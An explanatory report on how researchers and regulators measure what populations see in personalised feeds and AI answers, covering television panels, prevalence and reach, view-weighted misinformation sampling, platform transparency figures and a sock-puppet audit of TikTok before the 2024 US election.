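# Measuring what large populations see in personalised feeds and AI answers

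## What it means to know what a population sees

A personalised feed is a stream of content that software, known as a recommender system, chooses and orders for one user. Examples include TikTok's For You page, YouTube's home page and Facebook's main feed. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT also produce private content, since they write a fresh answer to each user's question. Regulators, researchers and journalists often want to know what these services show whole populations, such as how much false information about an election voters see or how many children see posts that encourage self-harm. An outsider can't find this out by opening the app, because it shows them only their own private feed.

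### The television panel

It was easier to measure what people saw on television. A broadcaster sends the same programme to everyone who tunes in, so a regulator who records it once has what every viewer could have seen. The only unknown is who watched, which the industry estimates from panels of households.

Barb, the body that produces Britain's television ratings, runs a panel of 7,000 homes with about 16,000 people. A meter on each TV set samples the sound and converts it into digital fingerprints, which Barb collects every night and matches to a library of known programmes. The meter cannot detect who is in the room, so each member of the household presses their own button on a special remote control when they enter and leave.

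The panel has to resemble the country. Thinkbox's *Barb* (2023), a guide from the marketing body for British commercial television, describes a separate survey of about 53,000 household interviews a year, which establishes the population's make-up and the equipment it owns. Barb then gives each panel member a weight, which is the number of people that member represents. Weights matter because the sample is deliberately unbalanced. In an earlier panel of 5,100 homes, Barb recruited extra households in Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and some English regions, where a proportional sample would have been too small to use. Each person in that panel represented roughly 5,000 others on average.

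Panels can follow people onto other devices. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, combines a television panel of 1,200 households with 2,000 people who have metering software on their computers, tablets and phones. It is harder to follow people onto other services. In July 2025 Barb began to report TV-set viewing of 200 popular YouTube channels (Barb, 2025), which made up only a fraction of all YouTube viewing, according to The Media Leader's *Barb begins reporting TV-set viewing of YouTube channels*. NewscastStudio's *Google issues cease-and-desist over YouTube channel viewing metrics* (2026) reported that Barb and its research partner Kantar Media had paused the service within months. Google, which owns YouTube, accused them of breaking its terms of service by using data that helped to link viewing sessions to individual creators. Barb still had its panel homes but could no longer identify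 which creators' channels they watched.

### Why a feed has no common programme

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, liken a recommender system to a newspaper editor who works for a single reader, choosing which items to present and which to withhold. The system has some information about the person, such as age, gender or location, and it records whether they click, like, comment on, share or ignore each item. It then estimates which kinds of item the person engages with and prioritises those kinds in the feed. Because the person can respond only to items the system has picked, its earlier estimates shape the evidence for its later ones.

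Because of this loop, researchers cannot test the system by trying every kind of user and recording the output. If a person could only watch or skip each item, a hundred items would allow 2¹⁰⁰ different histories, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, even without varying the person's age or location. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) models the system as an unknown rule that turns attributes and history into content. It describes the space of possible inputs as "enormous" and an exhaustive search as infeasible.

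An investigator also cannot run the same test twice, because recommendations depend partly on what other users have been doing, and that changes between runs. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, makes this point in *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) and gives an example. In July 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* set hundreds of automated accounts to watch TikTok and reported that they were quickly shown narrow streams of similar videos. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such effect. TikTok may have changed in between, or the two sets of accounts may have behaved differently. In either case, neither experiment could show how many real users' feeds had narrowed.

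### Supply, exposure, attention and engagement

"What people see" can loosely mean four different quantities. Supply is everything that users and publishers post on a service. Exposure is what appears on a particular person's screen. Attention is how much notice the person gives it, and engagement is what the person then does, such as clicking, liking, commenting or sharing.

Outsiders can often sample the content available on a service by searching it, but views are spread very unevenly across that content. Facebook (2019) observed that a few posts can go viral quickly while others stay online for years without anyone seeing them. If 1% of posts are harmful, the harmful share of views could be 0.01% or 10%.

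Measured exposure depends on how a platform defines a view. Facebook counts one when an item covers at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second, according to the companion guide to the *Widely Viewed Content Report* from Meta, Facebook's parent company. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, even when a video starts only because the cursor rested on its thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). A thumbnail that does not start to play is not counted, though the user may well have read the title and looked at the picture.

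A quarter of a second of viewing is hardly attention. YouTube keeps its older, stricter count as "engaged views", which require the user to click to watch or stay past the opening seconds. *Podtrac says YouTube's new view count overstates podcast attention by 36%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the measurement firm Podtrac compared the new count with engaged views for 84.2 million views on podcast channels. It found that 64% of the views of podcast episodes were engaged, as were 58% of the views of other videos on the same channels. The sample covers two days and one kind of channel, so the percentages will not carry over to YouTube as a whole, but they give an idea of how many exposures end almost as soon as they begin.

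An engaged view measures attention, despite its name. Engagement in the usual sense, such as liking or commenting, is rarer and more selective. A teenager can watch a video about self-harm to the end several times without doing either. Likes and comments are the easiest traces for outsiders to collect, but they under-represent what people watch without reacting.

Of the four quantities, exposure is the one that a recommender system decides directly, and it is the nearest equivalent of a broadcast.

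### The exposure table

A table of what a population sees would have a row for each person, a column for each item, and a mark in the cell for every time the service showed that person that item. If one person sees the same post every morning for a week, the cell holds seven marks. In Facebook's guide, these count as seven views and one viewer.

We can flag the columns that belong to one kind of content, such as posts that encourage self-harm. For person *i*, let *nᵢ* be the number of marks in the whole row and *hᵢ* the number in flagged columns. Let *wᵢ* be the person's weight, as in a television panel. If the table covers the whole population, every weight is 1.

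Prevalence = (sum of *wᵢ* × *hᵢ* over all people) ÷ (sum of *wᵢ* × *nᵢ* over all people)

Reach at *k* = (sum of *wᵢ* over people with *hᵢ* of at least *k*) ÷ (sum of *wᵢ* over all people)

Prevalence is the share of all exposures that are to a given kind of content. Reach is the share of people who saw that kind of content at least *k* times, where *k* is often 1.

For example, a researcher recruits 50 teenagers and 50 adults from a population of 100,000 teenagers and 900,000 adults. Half of the teenagers and none of the adults have seen the content, so unweighted reach is 25%. Weighting counts each teenager as 2,000 people and each adult as 18,000. The 25 exposed teenagers then represent 50,000 of the million people, so weighted reach is 5%.

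The same prevalence can occur with very different reach. If 1,000 people each see 100 items, and 1,000 of those 100,000 exposures are harmful, prevalence is 1% whether the harmful exposures are concentrated among a few people or spread across all of them.

| How the 1,000 harmful exposures fall | Prevalence | Reach (at least once) | Reach (at least ten times) | Share of harmful exposures going to the most exposed 1% of people |
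|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each to 1,000 people | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Ten each to 100 people | 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 each to ten people | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% |

In the top row, everyone has seen one bad item. In the bottom row, 990 people have seen none and ten have seen only bad items. The last column measures concentration, which a regulator would need to know to distinguish a mild nuisance for everyone from an emergency for a few.

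Prevalence also counts exposures rather than people, so heavy users dominate it. If one person sees 1,000 items, 50 of them harmful, and another sees 10 harmless items, prevalence across the two is about 5%, but the average of their individual shares is 2.5%.

Platforms have tended to publish prevalence. Facebook estimates it by sampling views and labelling the content in them, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one. The company compares this to an air-quality station measuring the concentration of a pollutant. The comparison fits the sampling method better than the audience, because neighbours breathe much the same air, whereas two users of one service may see no items in common. A sample that ignores which user each view belongs to cannot be used to distinguish between the three rows of the table above.

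In a complaint against Meta, the State of Tennessee objects to the company publicising an estimate that 0.05% to 0.06% of views were of violating content. The state argues that such figures mislead people about how often users of Instagram, which Meta owns, encounter harm. The same average can describe very different patterns of exposure. At 0.055%, about one view in 1,800 is violating, and someone who scrolls past 300 items a day sees 2,100 in a week. If violating views fell at random, roughly two-thirds of such users would see at least one in a given week. If they were concentrated, a few users would see a great many and most would see none.

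Surveys estimate reach by asking people what they have seen. In June 2026 the Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a British suicide-prevention charity, reported that 34% of children had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the previous week, compared with 37% a year earlier, a difference that was not statistically significant. A 2021 Meta survey found that nearly one in five Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, according to a court filing described by Claims Journal (2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". His criticism has some merit, since respondents forget and apply their own standards of what counts. But a figure such as 34% does not contradict a prevalence of 0.05%, because the two measure different quantities and concern different content.

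Surveys can also measure repetition. The research agency Revealing Reality (2025) found that among children who had seen content about dieting or restrictive eating in the previous week, 20% had seen it ten or more times on at least one platform. Of the children who had seen content that encouraged eating disorders, 42% had also seen slimness presented as desirable ten or more times. Counting only violating posts would miss this repeated exposure to milder material.

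### Four sources of error

Nobody outside a platform has the full table, and every method of estimating it can go wrong in four ways: people or devices may be missing, the participants may differ from the population, the recording may be faulty, and the content may be mislabelled.

Which devices a measurement misses depends on where the instrument sits. Barb's panel homes have a second meter on the wifi router, which picks up streaming and video-sharing inside the home but misses a phone on a bus. AlgorithmWatch notes that automated accounts are far easier to run in a desktop browser than in a phone app, though most users are on the app. Several people may also share one device, such as a television set. YouTube used to count one viewer per session on a TV set. It now adds an estimate of the others in the room, based on things like demographics, video genre and time of day, because it cannot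 count them, as Hutchinson (2026) explained in *YouTube adds co-view counts to CTV metrics*. Facebook's "viewers" are accounts, so a person with two accounts counts as two viewers.

A persistent weakness of volunteer research is that its participants are unrepresentative. One researcher told AlgorithmWatch that only auditing enthusiasts will install a browser plug-in that records their feeds. Weighting can correct for having too many young men in the sample, but not for curiosity about algorithms or any other trait that affects a feed and hasn't been measured in the population.

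Faulty recording means recording that someone saw an item they didn't see, or failing to record one they did. For example, a panel member may forget to press the button that records their viewing, a survey respondent may misremember what they saw last week, or a log may count a video that was on screen for only one frame.

Labelling errors distort prevalence estimates most when the content is rare. Suppose 0.05% of views are truly harmful, and a reviewer or software catches all of them but also flags one harmless view in a thousand by mistake. The measured prevalence would be 0.15%, three times the truth, and two out of three flagged views would be false alarms. Changing the labelling method can therefore shift a published trend even when the feeds stay the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company's next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence,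 so comparisons across that change will need care.

### The part of the table that each method observes

Public view counts give the total views for each item but don't show how those views are distributed across people, so the number of people reached could lie anywhere between wide bounds.

Test accounts, which investigators run to record what a service shows them, add artificial rows. Such a row can be complete and accurate, and because the investigator controls the behaviour that produced it, it is useful for testing how the system responds to a change in age or interests. But it doesn't represent a real person, so no weight can make it represent a share of the population.

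Two other methods collect a few real rows. In data donation, users ask a service for the records it holds on them and share a copy with researchers. In a screen panel, recruits agree to have their screens or browser pages recorded. Donated records can cover the period before the study, but they contain only what the service chose to log. Screen recordings start on the day a person joins, but they can cover several services at once. Covering several services matters for measuring reach, because a child who sees one harmful video on each of three apps appears in the three companies' figures as three children with one exposure each.

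A table of which people saw which items is harder to use for chatbots. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, so nearly every answer's column has only one mark. Researchers have to group answers by subject before measures of prevalence or reach are meaningful.

Only a platform's own logs contain the whole table, and they cover only that platform. Knott and colleagues reviewed the available methods for studying how recommender systems affect users and concluded that the best ones exist only inside the companies. AlgorithmWatch reached a similar conclusion, because drawing a representative sample requires knowing who all the users are, and only the companies know that. It added that few companies are credible enough for outsiders to take their published results seriously. The European Union's Digital Services Act tries to address this by giving regulators and approved researchers a legal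 right to request data that the platforms would otherwise keep to themselves.

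## Counting public posts and their views

An outsider who can't see anyone's feed can still collect public posts and read the view counter on each one. In the exposure table, each counter is the total of one column. Researchers use these totals to estimate what share of views goes to false or harmful content, but the totals are a much poorer guide to how many people saw that content.

### Sampling videos by their identifiers

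Describing what a service holds requires a fair sample of its posts. Searching the service won't produce one, because the search function picks and ranks its results. Some researchers instead guess web addresses, much as pollsters dial random telephone numbers. Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier in its address, so someone who tries identifiers at random is as likely to find an obscure video as a famous one.

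YouTube has about 18.4 quintillion possible video identifiers. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Dialing for Videos* that the site held about 13 billion public videos, so a random guess would find one about once in 1.4 billion attempts. To get round this, they used a method that tests many identifiers in a single search.

TikTok's identifiers are easier to guess because they follow a pattern. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) found that the first 32 of an identifier's 64 binary digits give the second at which a user created the post, and the next ten give the millisecond. The remaining 22 digits allow about 4.2 million combinations, but the patterns in 225,000 known posts left only 504 worth trying. The team requested all 504 for every millisecond between 5 and 6 pm UTC on 10 April 2024, about 1.8 billion addresses in total. They estimate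 that this method can find more than 99% of posts.

Users had created about 12 million posts in that hour, of which some 5 million were still available. From a further sample of one minute in every hour, the team estimated that users created 269 million posts that day. The requests took five months, and more posts were deleted in the meantime. Of the posts checked after 26 days, 12% had been deleted, compared with 20% of those checked after 215 days. An error message shows that a missing post once existed, but not what was in it or how many people had seen it. If TikTok removes a harmful video after a million views, this kind of sample does not count those views.

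*TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) provides tools for drawing random samples from YouTube and TikTok. TikTok's own interface for researchers has a "random" option, but it returns very few videos. In a test described in *WhichTok?* (2026), a search for one popular hashtag over February 2026 returned 88 videos with the option on and more than 1,000 with it off.

### Why supply says little about exposure

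The median YouTube video has 39 views, but YouTube tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000, according to *How big is YouTube?* by Ethan Zuckerman, a member of the YouTube sampling team. The research firm Omdia put the total at 29 billion videos at the end of 2025 and found that the least-watched 99% accounted for 9% of viewing time (*YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). A random sample of 1,000 videos would therefore contain about ten from the 1% that account for the other 91%, and an estimate of what people watch would depend almost entirely on those ten.

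The TikTok sample shows that the number of posts on a subject can be a poor guide to how many views they get. Steel's team grouped the hour's videos by subject and found 410 posts about Palestinian protests, averaging 440 views each, and 300 posts set in medical examinations and healthcare, averaging 28,800. The medical group had fewer posts but about 48 times as many views in total.

Random samples are still the right tool for studying what a platform contains. In *One Platform, Four Languages*, McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman used them to compare English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian videos on YouTube, and found that English videos were the least likely to be in the "News & Politics" category. Zuckerman and McGrady also warn against the opposite mistake of judging what YouTube contains from its popular videos.

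### Weighting posts by their views

Researchers can estimate what people see, rather than what is posted, by sampling posts with probability proportional to their views. The largest public project of this kind in Europe is SIMODS, led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. It measures misinformation on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) covers four weeks in March and April 2025, and its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers October 2025.

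The project asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, but only LinkedIn supplied one. For the others, the team searched for about 100 keywords in each language on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants". The rest were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". The second wave collected 3.3 million posts, which had 18 billion views in total.

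After a language model filtered out irrelevant posts, the team drew a view-weighted sample of about 500 posts per platform and country. A professional fact-checker labelled every post in the sample, and a second independently checked a fifth of them. In the second wave, the two agreed 85% of the time.

Science Feedback defines the prevalence of misinformation as

misinformation ÷ (misinformation + credible posts + unverifiable posts, such as opinions)

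| Platform | March–April 2025 (95% interval) | October 2025 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% (17.7–22.6) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) |
| Facebook | 13.4% (11.5–15.4) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) |
| YouTube | 8.5% (6.9–10.2) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) |
| Instagram | 8.0% (6.4–9.4) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% (1.3–3.2) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) |

These percentages cover only posts on the chosen topics, so they exclude much of what people see, such as dance videos, football and recipes. The 25% for TikTok means that about a quarter of view-weighted posts on those topics were false or misleading. The denominator also excludes posts that the fact-checkers labelled abusive, or "borderline" because they fed a misleading narrative without an outright falsehood. Adding those two groups to the denominator alone would lower TikTok's figure to about 19%. Counting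 them as harmful too, as Science Feedback does in a separate measure of "problematic" content, raises it to 43%.

When choosing keywords, the fact-checkers dropped any ambiguous or misinformation-related term whose first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation. This kept the searches productive but probably made the collection richer in misinformation than public debate on those topics as a whole. Weighting by views can't correct for this, because a popular post that matches none of the keywords is never collected.

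*Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the first wave's results depended on the keywords. The team redrew the keyword list at random many times, so that some keywords appeared twice and others dropped out, and recalculated prevalence each time. They also simulated the labelling errors that the second fact-checkers had revealed. Accounting for both widened TikTok's interval from 17.9–22.6% to 14.8–26.9%, and most of the widening came from the keywords. Even the wider interval is a minimum, because redrawing the same keywords can't show what a different list would have found. The team had no keyword records for Facebook, Instagram or LinkedIn, so the narrower intervals for those platforms omit this uncertainty.

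### The prevalence figures that platforms publish

A platform can sample views directly from its logs, without keywords. YouTube, like Facebook, has reviewers label such a sample. It publishes a "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Google's *Transparency Report* puts this rate, which excludes spam, at 0.08% to 0.09% in the last quarter of 2024, down from 0.63% to 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017.

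This doesn't contradict the 12.3% that SIMODS found on YouTube, because that figure concerns only five topics and much misinformation doesn't break YouTube's rules. If posts of the kind SIMODS counts received 5% of all YouTube views (an invented figure, since nobody outside Google knows the real one), misinformation on those topics would account for about 0.6% of the total.

The violative view rate can also change without any change in what people watch. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of revisions to the figures, attributes a slight rise in early 2025 to stricter rules on gambling content. Views of videos that the old rules had allowed began to count as violative.

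Outsiders can check very little of this because they don't know which views Google sampled or how the reviewers judged each video. They also can't easily repeat the exercise, because violations are rare. At a rate of 0.085%, a view-weighted sample of 2,000 videos, about the number SIMODS labels per platform, would contain fewer than two violations on average. YouTube may also have removed some of the violating videos before an outsider could collect them.

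Google commissioned and paid for *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment of the statistical design by Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Analysis Group (2021), a consultancy he is affiliated with, Barnett read company documents, interviewed Google's data scientists, analysed "illustrative summary data" and found the method "thoroughly sensible". His assessment gives some reassurance about the design, but he did not independently recount the views or check the reviewers' decisions.

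### How many people the views could represent

Even with a perfect prevalence figure and an accurate view count for every harmful video, an outsider can only set bounds on how many people those videos reached.

Let *V* be the total views of all the harmful videos, *M* the views of the most-viewed one, and *N* the population. Assume for now that nobody watches the same video twice. The most-viewed video then has *M* different viewers, so reach, the number of people who saw at least one harmful video, is at least *M*. It is exactly *M* if everyone who watched the other videos also watched this one. Reach is highest when the views are spread across as many people as possible, which makes it *V*, or *N* if *N* is smaller.

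*M* ≤ people reached ≤ the smaller of *V* and *N*

If 1,000 harmful videos have 1,000 views each, in a population of at least a million, they could have reached anywhere from 1,000 to 1,000,000 people. The view counts would be the same whether 1,000 people each watched all 1,000 videos or a million people each watched one.

Repeated exposure is just as uncertain. The number of people who saw ten or more of these videos could be anywhere from zero, if every view came from a different person, to 100,000, if each viewer saw exactly ten.

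The range is narrower when one video dominates. If one harmful video has 900,000 views and another 100 have 1,000 each, between 900,000 and 1,000,000 people saw at least one. Public counters can therefore give a good idea of the reach of one viral falsehood. They are least informative about harm spread across many little-watched videos, such as a stream of videos about extreme dieting.

Repeat views lower the minimum number of people reached. If each person can account for up to five views of a video, the 1,000 videos in the first example might have reached only 200 people. If there is no limit, one person could have produced all one million views. The maximum doesn't change, because a view can't come from more than one account, though several people may watch on one screen.

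Public counters also don't divide views by age or country. In the first example, children might account for all or none of the million views. For YouTube and TikTok, SIMODS searched for videos that were available in each of its four countries, but the view counts could include views from elsewhere. The fact-checkers excluded Spanish-language posts about events in Latin America, but they would keep a Spanish-language video about a supposed cancer cure, including its views from Mexico and Argentina. The result for "Spain" therefore partly reflects views by Spanish speakers elsewhere.

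### Exposure inferred from followed accounts

Lists of the accounts that people follow might supply some of the missing information about individuals. A researcher who knows whom a person follows and what those accounts post can estimate that person's row in the table by assuming that people see what the accounts they follow post. This assumption was more plausible when feeds showed every post from followed accounts in chronological order. A recommender system leaves out many of those posts and adds posts from accounts the person doesn't follow.

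For SIMODS, Science Feedback compared accounts that had repeatedly posted misinformation with accounts that almost always posted credible information. The misinformation accounts received about five times as many views per post per 1,000 followers on YouTube and X, and about twice as many on TikTok. An estimate based on follower numbers would therefore understate exposure to misinformation.

Suppose someone on X follows ten accounts of equal size that post equally often, and one of them spreads misinformation. The follower method would put that account's share of what the person sees at 10%. Now suppose its posts get five times as many views as each of the others'. If the extra views come from its followers, the share would be 5 in 14, or 36%. If they come from people who don't follow the account, 10% might be about right for this person, but the method would wrongly give zero for many others.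 Public counters can't distinguish between these cases because they don't separate followers' views from other people's.

Interactions such as likes, comments and shares are not a good substitute for views. When Science Feedback counted interactions on X, the misinformation accounts' advantage was about tenfold, twice their advantage in views. Using interactions to estimate exposure would therefore overstate the difference between the two groups of accounts.

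### Comparing platforms and tracking change

A regulator can still use view-weighted prevalence to judge whether misinformation takes up more of the debate on one platform than on another, or whether it is growing, because neither question depends on how the views are spread across people. Errors that affect all platforms similarly also matter less for comparisons than for absolute figures. If the keywords overcount misinformation on every platform, every percentage will be too high, but the ranking may still be right.

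Some of the differences between platforms remain after allowing for the known errors. In the reanalysis by Amarasinghe and colleagues, TikTok's widened interval (14.8–26.9%) lies entirely above those of YouTube (5.7–11.0%) and X (6.6–13.6%). The intervals for YouTube and X overlap too much to rank the two platforms. LinkedIn's low figure is harder to interpret because its posts came from a random sample while the other platforms' posts came from searches, which could account for part of the gap. The Facebook and Instagram samples differ in another way, because Meta lets researchers download posts only from verified or fairly large accounts.

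Platforms define a view differently, which is less of a problem for prevalence than for raw totals. Adding LinkedIn's views to TikTok's mixes two units, but prevalence is a ratio of views on the same platform. The definition still affects prevalence if false posts attract more fleeting views than accurate ones.

The results for Facebook, Instagram and X are encouraging for tracking change. Science Feedback used the same main tools to collect posts from them in both waves, and prevalence on each platform moved by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The clear increases were on TikTok and YouTube, but for the second wave the team had gained access to both companies' research interfaces and used different ranges of publication dates. The number of TikTok videos in the pool rose from about 15,000 to 107,000, while their average views fell from about 540,000 to 23,000. Weighting by views reduces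 the influence of the many videos with few views, but it can't show whether the first set of tools missed popular videos that the second set would have found.

Misinformation may have increased on both services, but the keywords alone could explain the difference on TikTok, where the second-wave figure of 25.0% falls inside the widened interval for the first wave. YouTube's 12.3% falls just outside its widened interval, but the second-wave figure also has a keyword error, which nobody has measured yet. YouTube's August 2026 change to its public view count would further complicate a third wave. To separate a change in content from a change in method, the team would need to run the old and new collection tools side by side and weight the same videos by both of YouTube's counts.

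## Test accounts on TikTok before the 2024 US election

Investigators can test whether a service treats one kind of user differently from another by opening accounts that differ in one respect and recording what the service shows each. Public view counts can't reveal such differences. A team at New York University Abu Dhabi ran such a test on TikTok from April 2024 until just after that year's US presidential election. The team found that accounts trained on Republican videos received a more one-sided feed than accounts trained on Democratic ones.

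### The logic of scripted accounts

Christian Sandvig and three colleagues set out the method in 2014 in *Auditing Algorithms*, a paper on detecting discrimination by internet platforms. They adapted an older field test in which two people who differ only in race enquire about the same flat. If landlords treat such pairs differently often enough, race is the likely reason. Online, a test account, or sock puppet, replaces each person.

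*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) describes the procedure in three steps. Investigators have each account watch chosen items so that the recommender system can infer its interests. They then record what the system recommends and compare the accounts statistically.

Two accounts that behave identically will still get different feeds, because new posts arrive constantly and platforms test different versions of their software on different users. A single pair of accounts is therefore weak evidence. In their YouTube tests, Chandio and colleagues made at least eight matched runs for each setting and kept them within seconds of each other.

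### Twenty-one phones a week

For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) in Abu Dhabi opened 21 new TikTok accounts every week, each on its own Samsung phone. Each account had a common American name and an age between 22 and 24. The team faked each phone's GPS position and routed its internet traffic so that it appeared to be in Manhattan, in Collin County in Texas or in Cobb County in Georgia. They reset every phone to its factory settings before opening the next week's accounts.

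In each state, three accounts a week watched Democratic videos and three watched Republican ones. Another three, all of which appeared to be in Georgia, did not get this training and served as a neutral baseline.

For the training videos, the team found 54 channels that each consistently supported one party. They paired Democratic channels with Republican ones that had similar numbers of followers and likes, and kept the ten closest pairs. Each account watched up to 400 recent videos, with at most 50 from each of eight channels, for one minute per video.

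After a 24-hour pause, the account scrolled through its For You feed for six days. It watched ten videos for up to ten seconds each, then stopped for an hour to avoid looking like a bot. It watched Democratic and Republican videos for the same amount of time, so its viewing gave TikTok no further information about its politics.

Of 567 attempted runs, 323 were usable. TikTok recognised some accounts as bots and suspended them, and some phones lost their internet connection. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own account of the project, describes how the Texas phones went offline for a stretch in July and August while nobody was available to fix them. Texas had usable results for only 18 of the 27 weeks, compared with 26 for New York and all 27 for Georgia.

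A run counted as usable if the account had watched at least 150 recommended videos. The team had planned a minimum of 500, but the accounts watched fewer videos than expected. To keep the comparison fair, the team paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week and cut the longer record to the length of the shorter one. The usable runs yielded 284,093 recommended videos, or about 880 each. Data collection ended on 11 November 2024, when TikTok stepped up bot detection.

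### What the accounts received

The team classified videos from their subtitles, which were available for about a quarter of the recommendations. Three language models judged whether each video was political and whether it supported or attacked either party, and the team used the majority answer. To check whether videos without subtitles differed, students watched 4,000 of them. They found less political content, but no significant difference in the balance between the parties.

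Ibrahim and colleagues count a video as same-party content if it supports the party whose videos they used to train the account, or attacks the other party. They count it as opposing content if it supports the other party or attacks the account's own. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more same-party content than Democratic accounts (11.8% in the detailed results). Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more opposing content than Republican accounts.

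These figures are differences in percentage points between shares of political videos, as the team's scores for each account make clear. A score is the share of an account's political videos that lean Republican minus the share that lean Democratic. If 60% lean Republican, 15% lean Democratic and the rest are neutral, the account scores +0.45. If TikTok had treated the two groups symmetrically, their average scores would have been equally far from zero. The Republican accounts' average was about 0.2 further from zero, roughly the sum of the two gaps (0.118 + 0.075 = 0.193).

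Almost all of the difference in opposing content came from attacks rather than from praise for the other side.

| Opposing content | Democratic accounts | Republican accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos supporting the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Videos attacking the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |

The attacks on Democrats that reached Democratic accounts mostly concerned a few subjects, including immigration, crime and foreign policy. Abortion was the main subject of the opposing videos that reached Republican accounts.

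Both groups' feeds became more partisan as the election approached. Every account was new, so this can't be because TikTok had collected more data on each one. Something else must have changed, such as the videos available, other users' behaviour or TikTok's software. The videos used to train the accounts may also have changed, since the accounts always watched each channel's latest ones.

### Whether engagement explains the gap

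TikTok might simply recommend popular videos, and Republican videos might have been more popular. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 48 models of a recommender system that relies only on public engagement figures (their methods section counts 39). Each model used one or more measures, such as likes, comments, plays or the channel's follower count. For each week, the team drew random samples from the videos that the accounts had seen up to then, with videos that had more likes, for example, being more likely to appear. They repeated each draw 100 times and calculated how far these simulated feeds leaned towards either party.

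All the models fell well short of the observed skew of 0.2, and many skewed Democratic, so popularity as measured by TikTok's public counters doesn't explain the result. But TikTok doesn't publish how long people watch each video, so the models couldn't include it. If viewers of Democratic channels tended to spend longer watching attacks on Democrats, a recommender system not designed to favour either party could produce the same skew.

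The team calculated that the Republican advantage in a combined measure of public engagement would have to be 9.4 times as large to account for the skew, so a small hidden difference in engagement is an unlikely explanation. A large difference in viewing time is still possible, but only TikTok could check for it.

The team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users about how their feeds had changed since March 2024. After adjusting for age, gender, race and education, Republicans reported a shift towards their own party's content that was 1.44 points larger than Democrats reported, on a scale from 0 to 10. This only weakly supports the test-account results. Respondents were recalling about a year of viewing, during which Trump won an election and took office, so any feed that followed the news would have shown more of him by the end. The sample was also 55% Republican and 31% Democratic, and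 82% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree.

### Whom the accounts represent

The difference between the two groups is evidence about the recommender system because the researchers decided which accounts watched which videos. Real Republican and Democratic users also differ in age, location, friends and hobbies, any of which could affect their feeds. The test accounts had no friends or hobbies, and the researchers gave both groups the same ages and locations.

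The Democratic and Republican training was not perfectly matched. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels used during the study belonged to elected officials, while the Republican channels tended to belong to independent creators. TikTok may have responded partly to this difference. The Republican training videos also contained somewhat more attacks on the other party. The team found that the share of attack videos in an account's training did not predict how many it was later recommended, but acknowledged that the imbalance may have contributed.

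Even with perfect matching, the accounts would not provide an estimate of what Americans saw. They add 323 artificial rows to the exposure table, all from an account's first week. The accounts posed as users aged 22 to 24 and watched each recommended video for at most ten seconds. All but the neutral accounts had first spent a day watching one party's videos. Real users do not behave like this. A real Democrat might soon have received fewer attacks on Kamala Harris after swiping past every one, or more after watching them angrily.

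The results also describe the mix of political videos, not their number. Suppose every Democratic user received the same mix as the Democratic test accounts, in which about 14% of political videos attacked Democrats. Someone who saw ten political videos a week would see one or two attacks, while someone who saw 500 would see about 70. To estimate how many of these attacks users saw nationwide, researchers would need to know how many political videos real users received.

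Many TikTok users may have seen very little political content before the election. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, ran about 200 test accounts around the 2024 US election and found that TikTok rarely showed them any news or politics. Even accounts that engaged only with news or politics received an average of 1.6 political videos and fewer than 0.3 news videos per browsing session. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) also used about 200 accounts and varied the mix of news channels and lifestyle influencers they followed. All the groups received campaign posts, but those that followed more news channels received more.

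Real users' feeds also varied by gender, which the Abu Dhabi team did not set out to test. In viewing histories from before the election, men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Trump, according to NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?*.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure anyone's opinions or votes. In their account of the project, they write that the findings do not show that TikTok "deliberately put its thumb on the scale". IBTimes UK's *'The Election Was Rigged'* (2026), however, claimed that the study "Confirms Tech Algorithms Systematically Pushed Trump to Victory".

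### Repeating older TikTok audits

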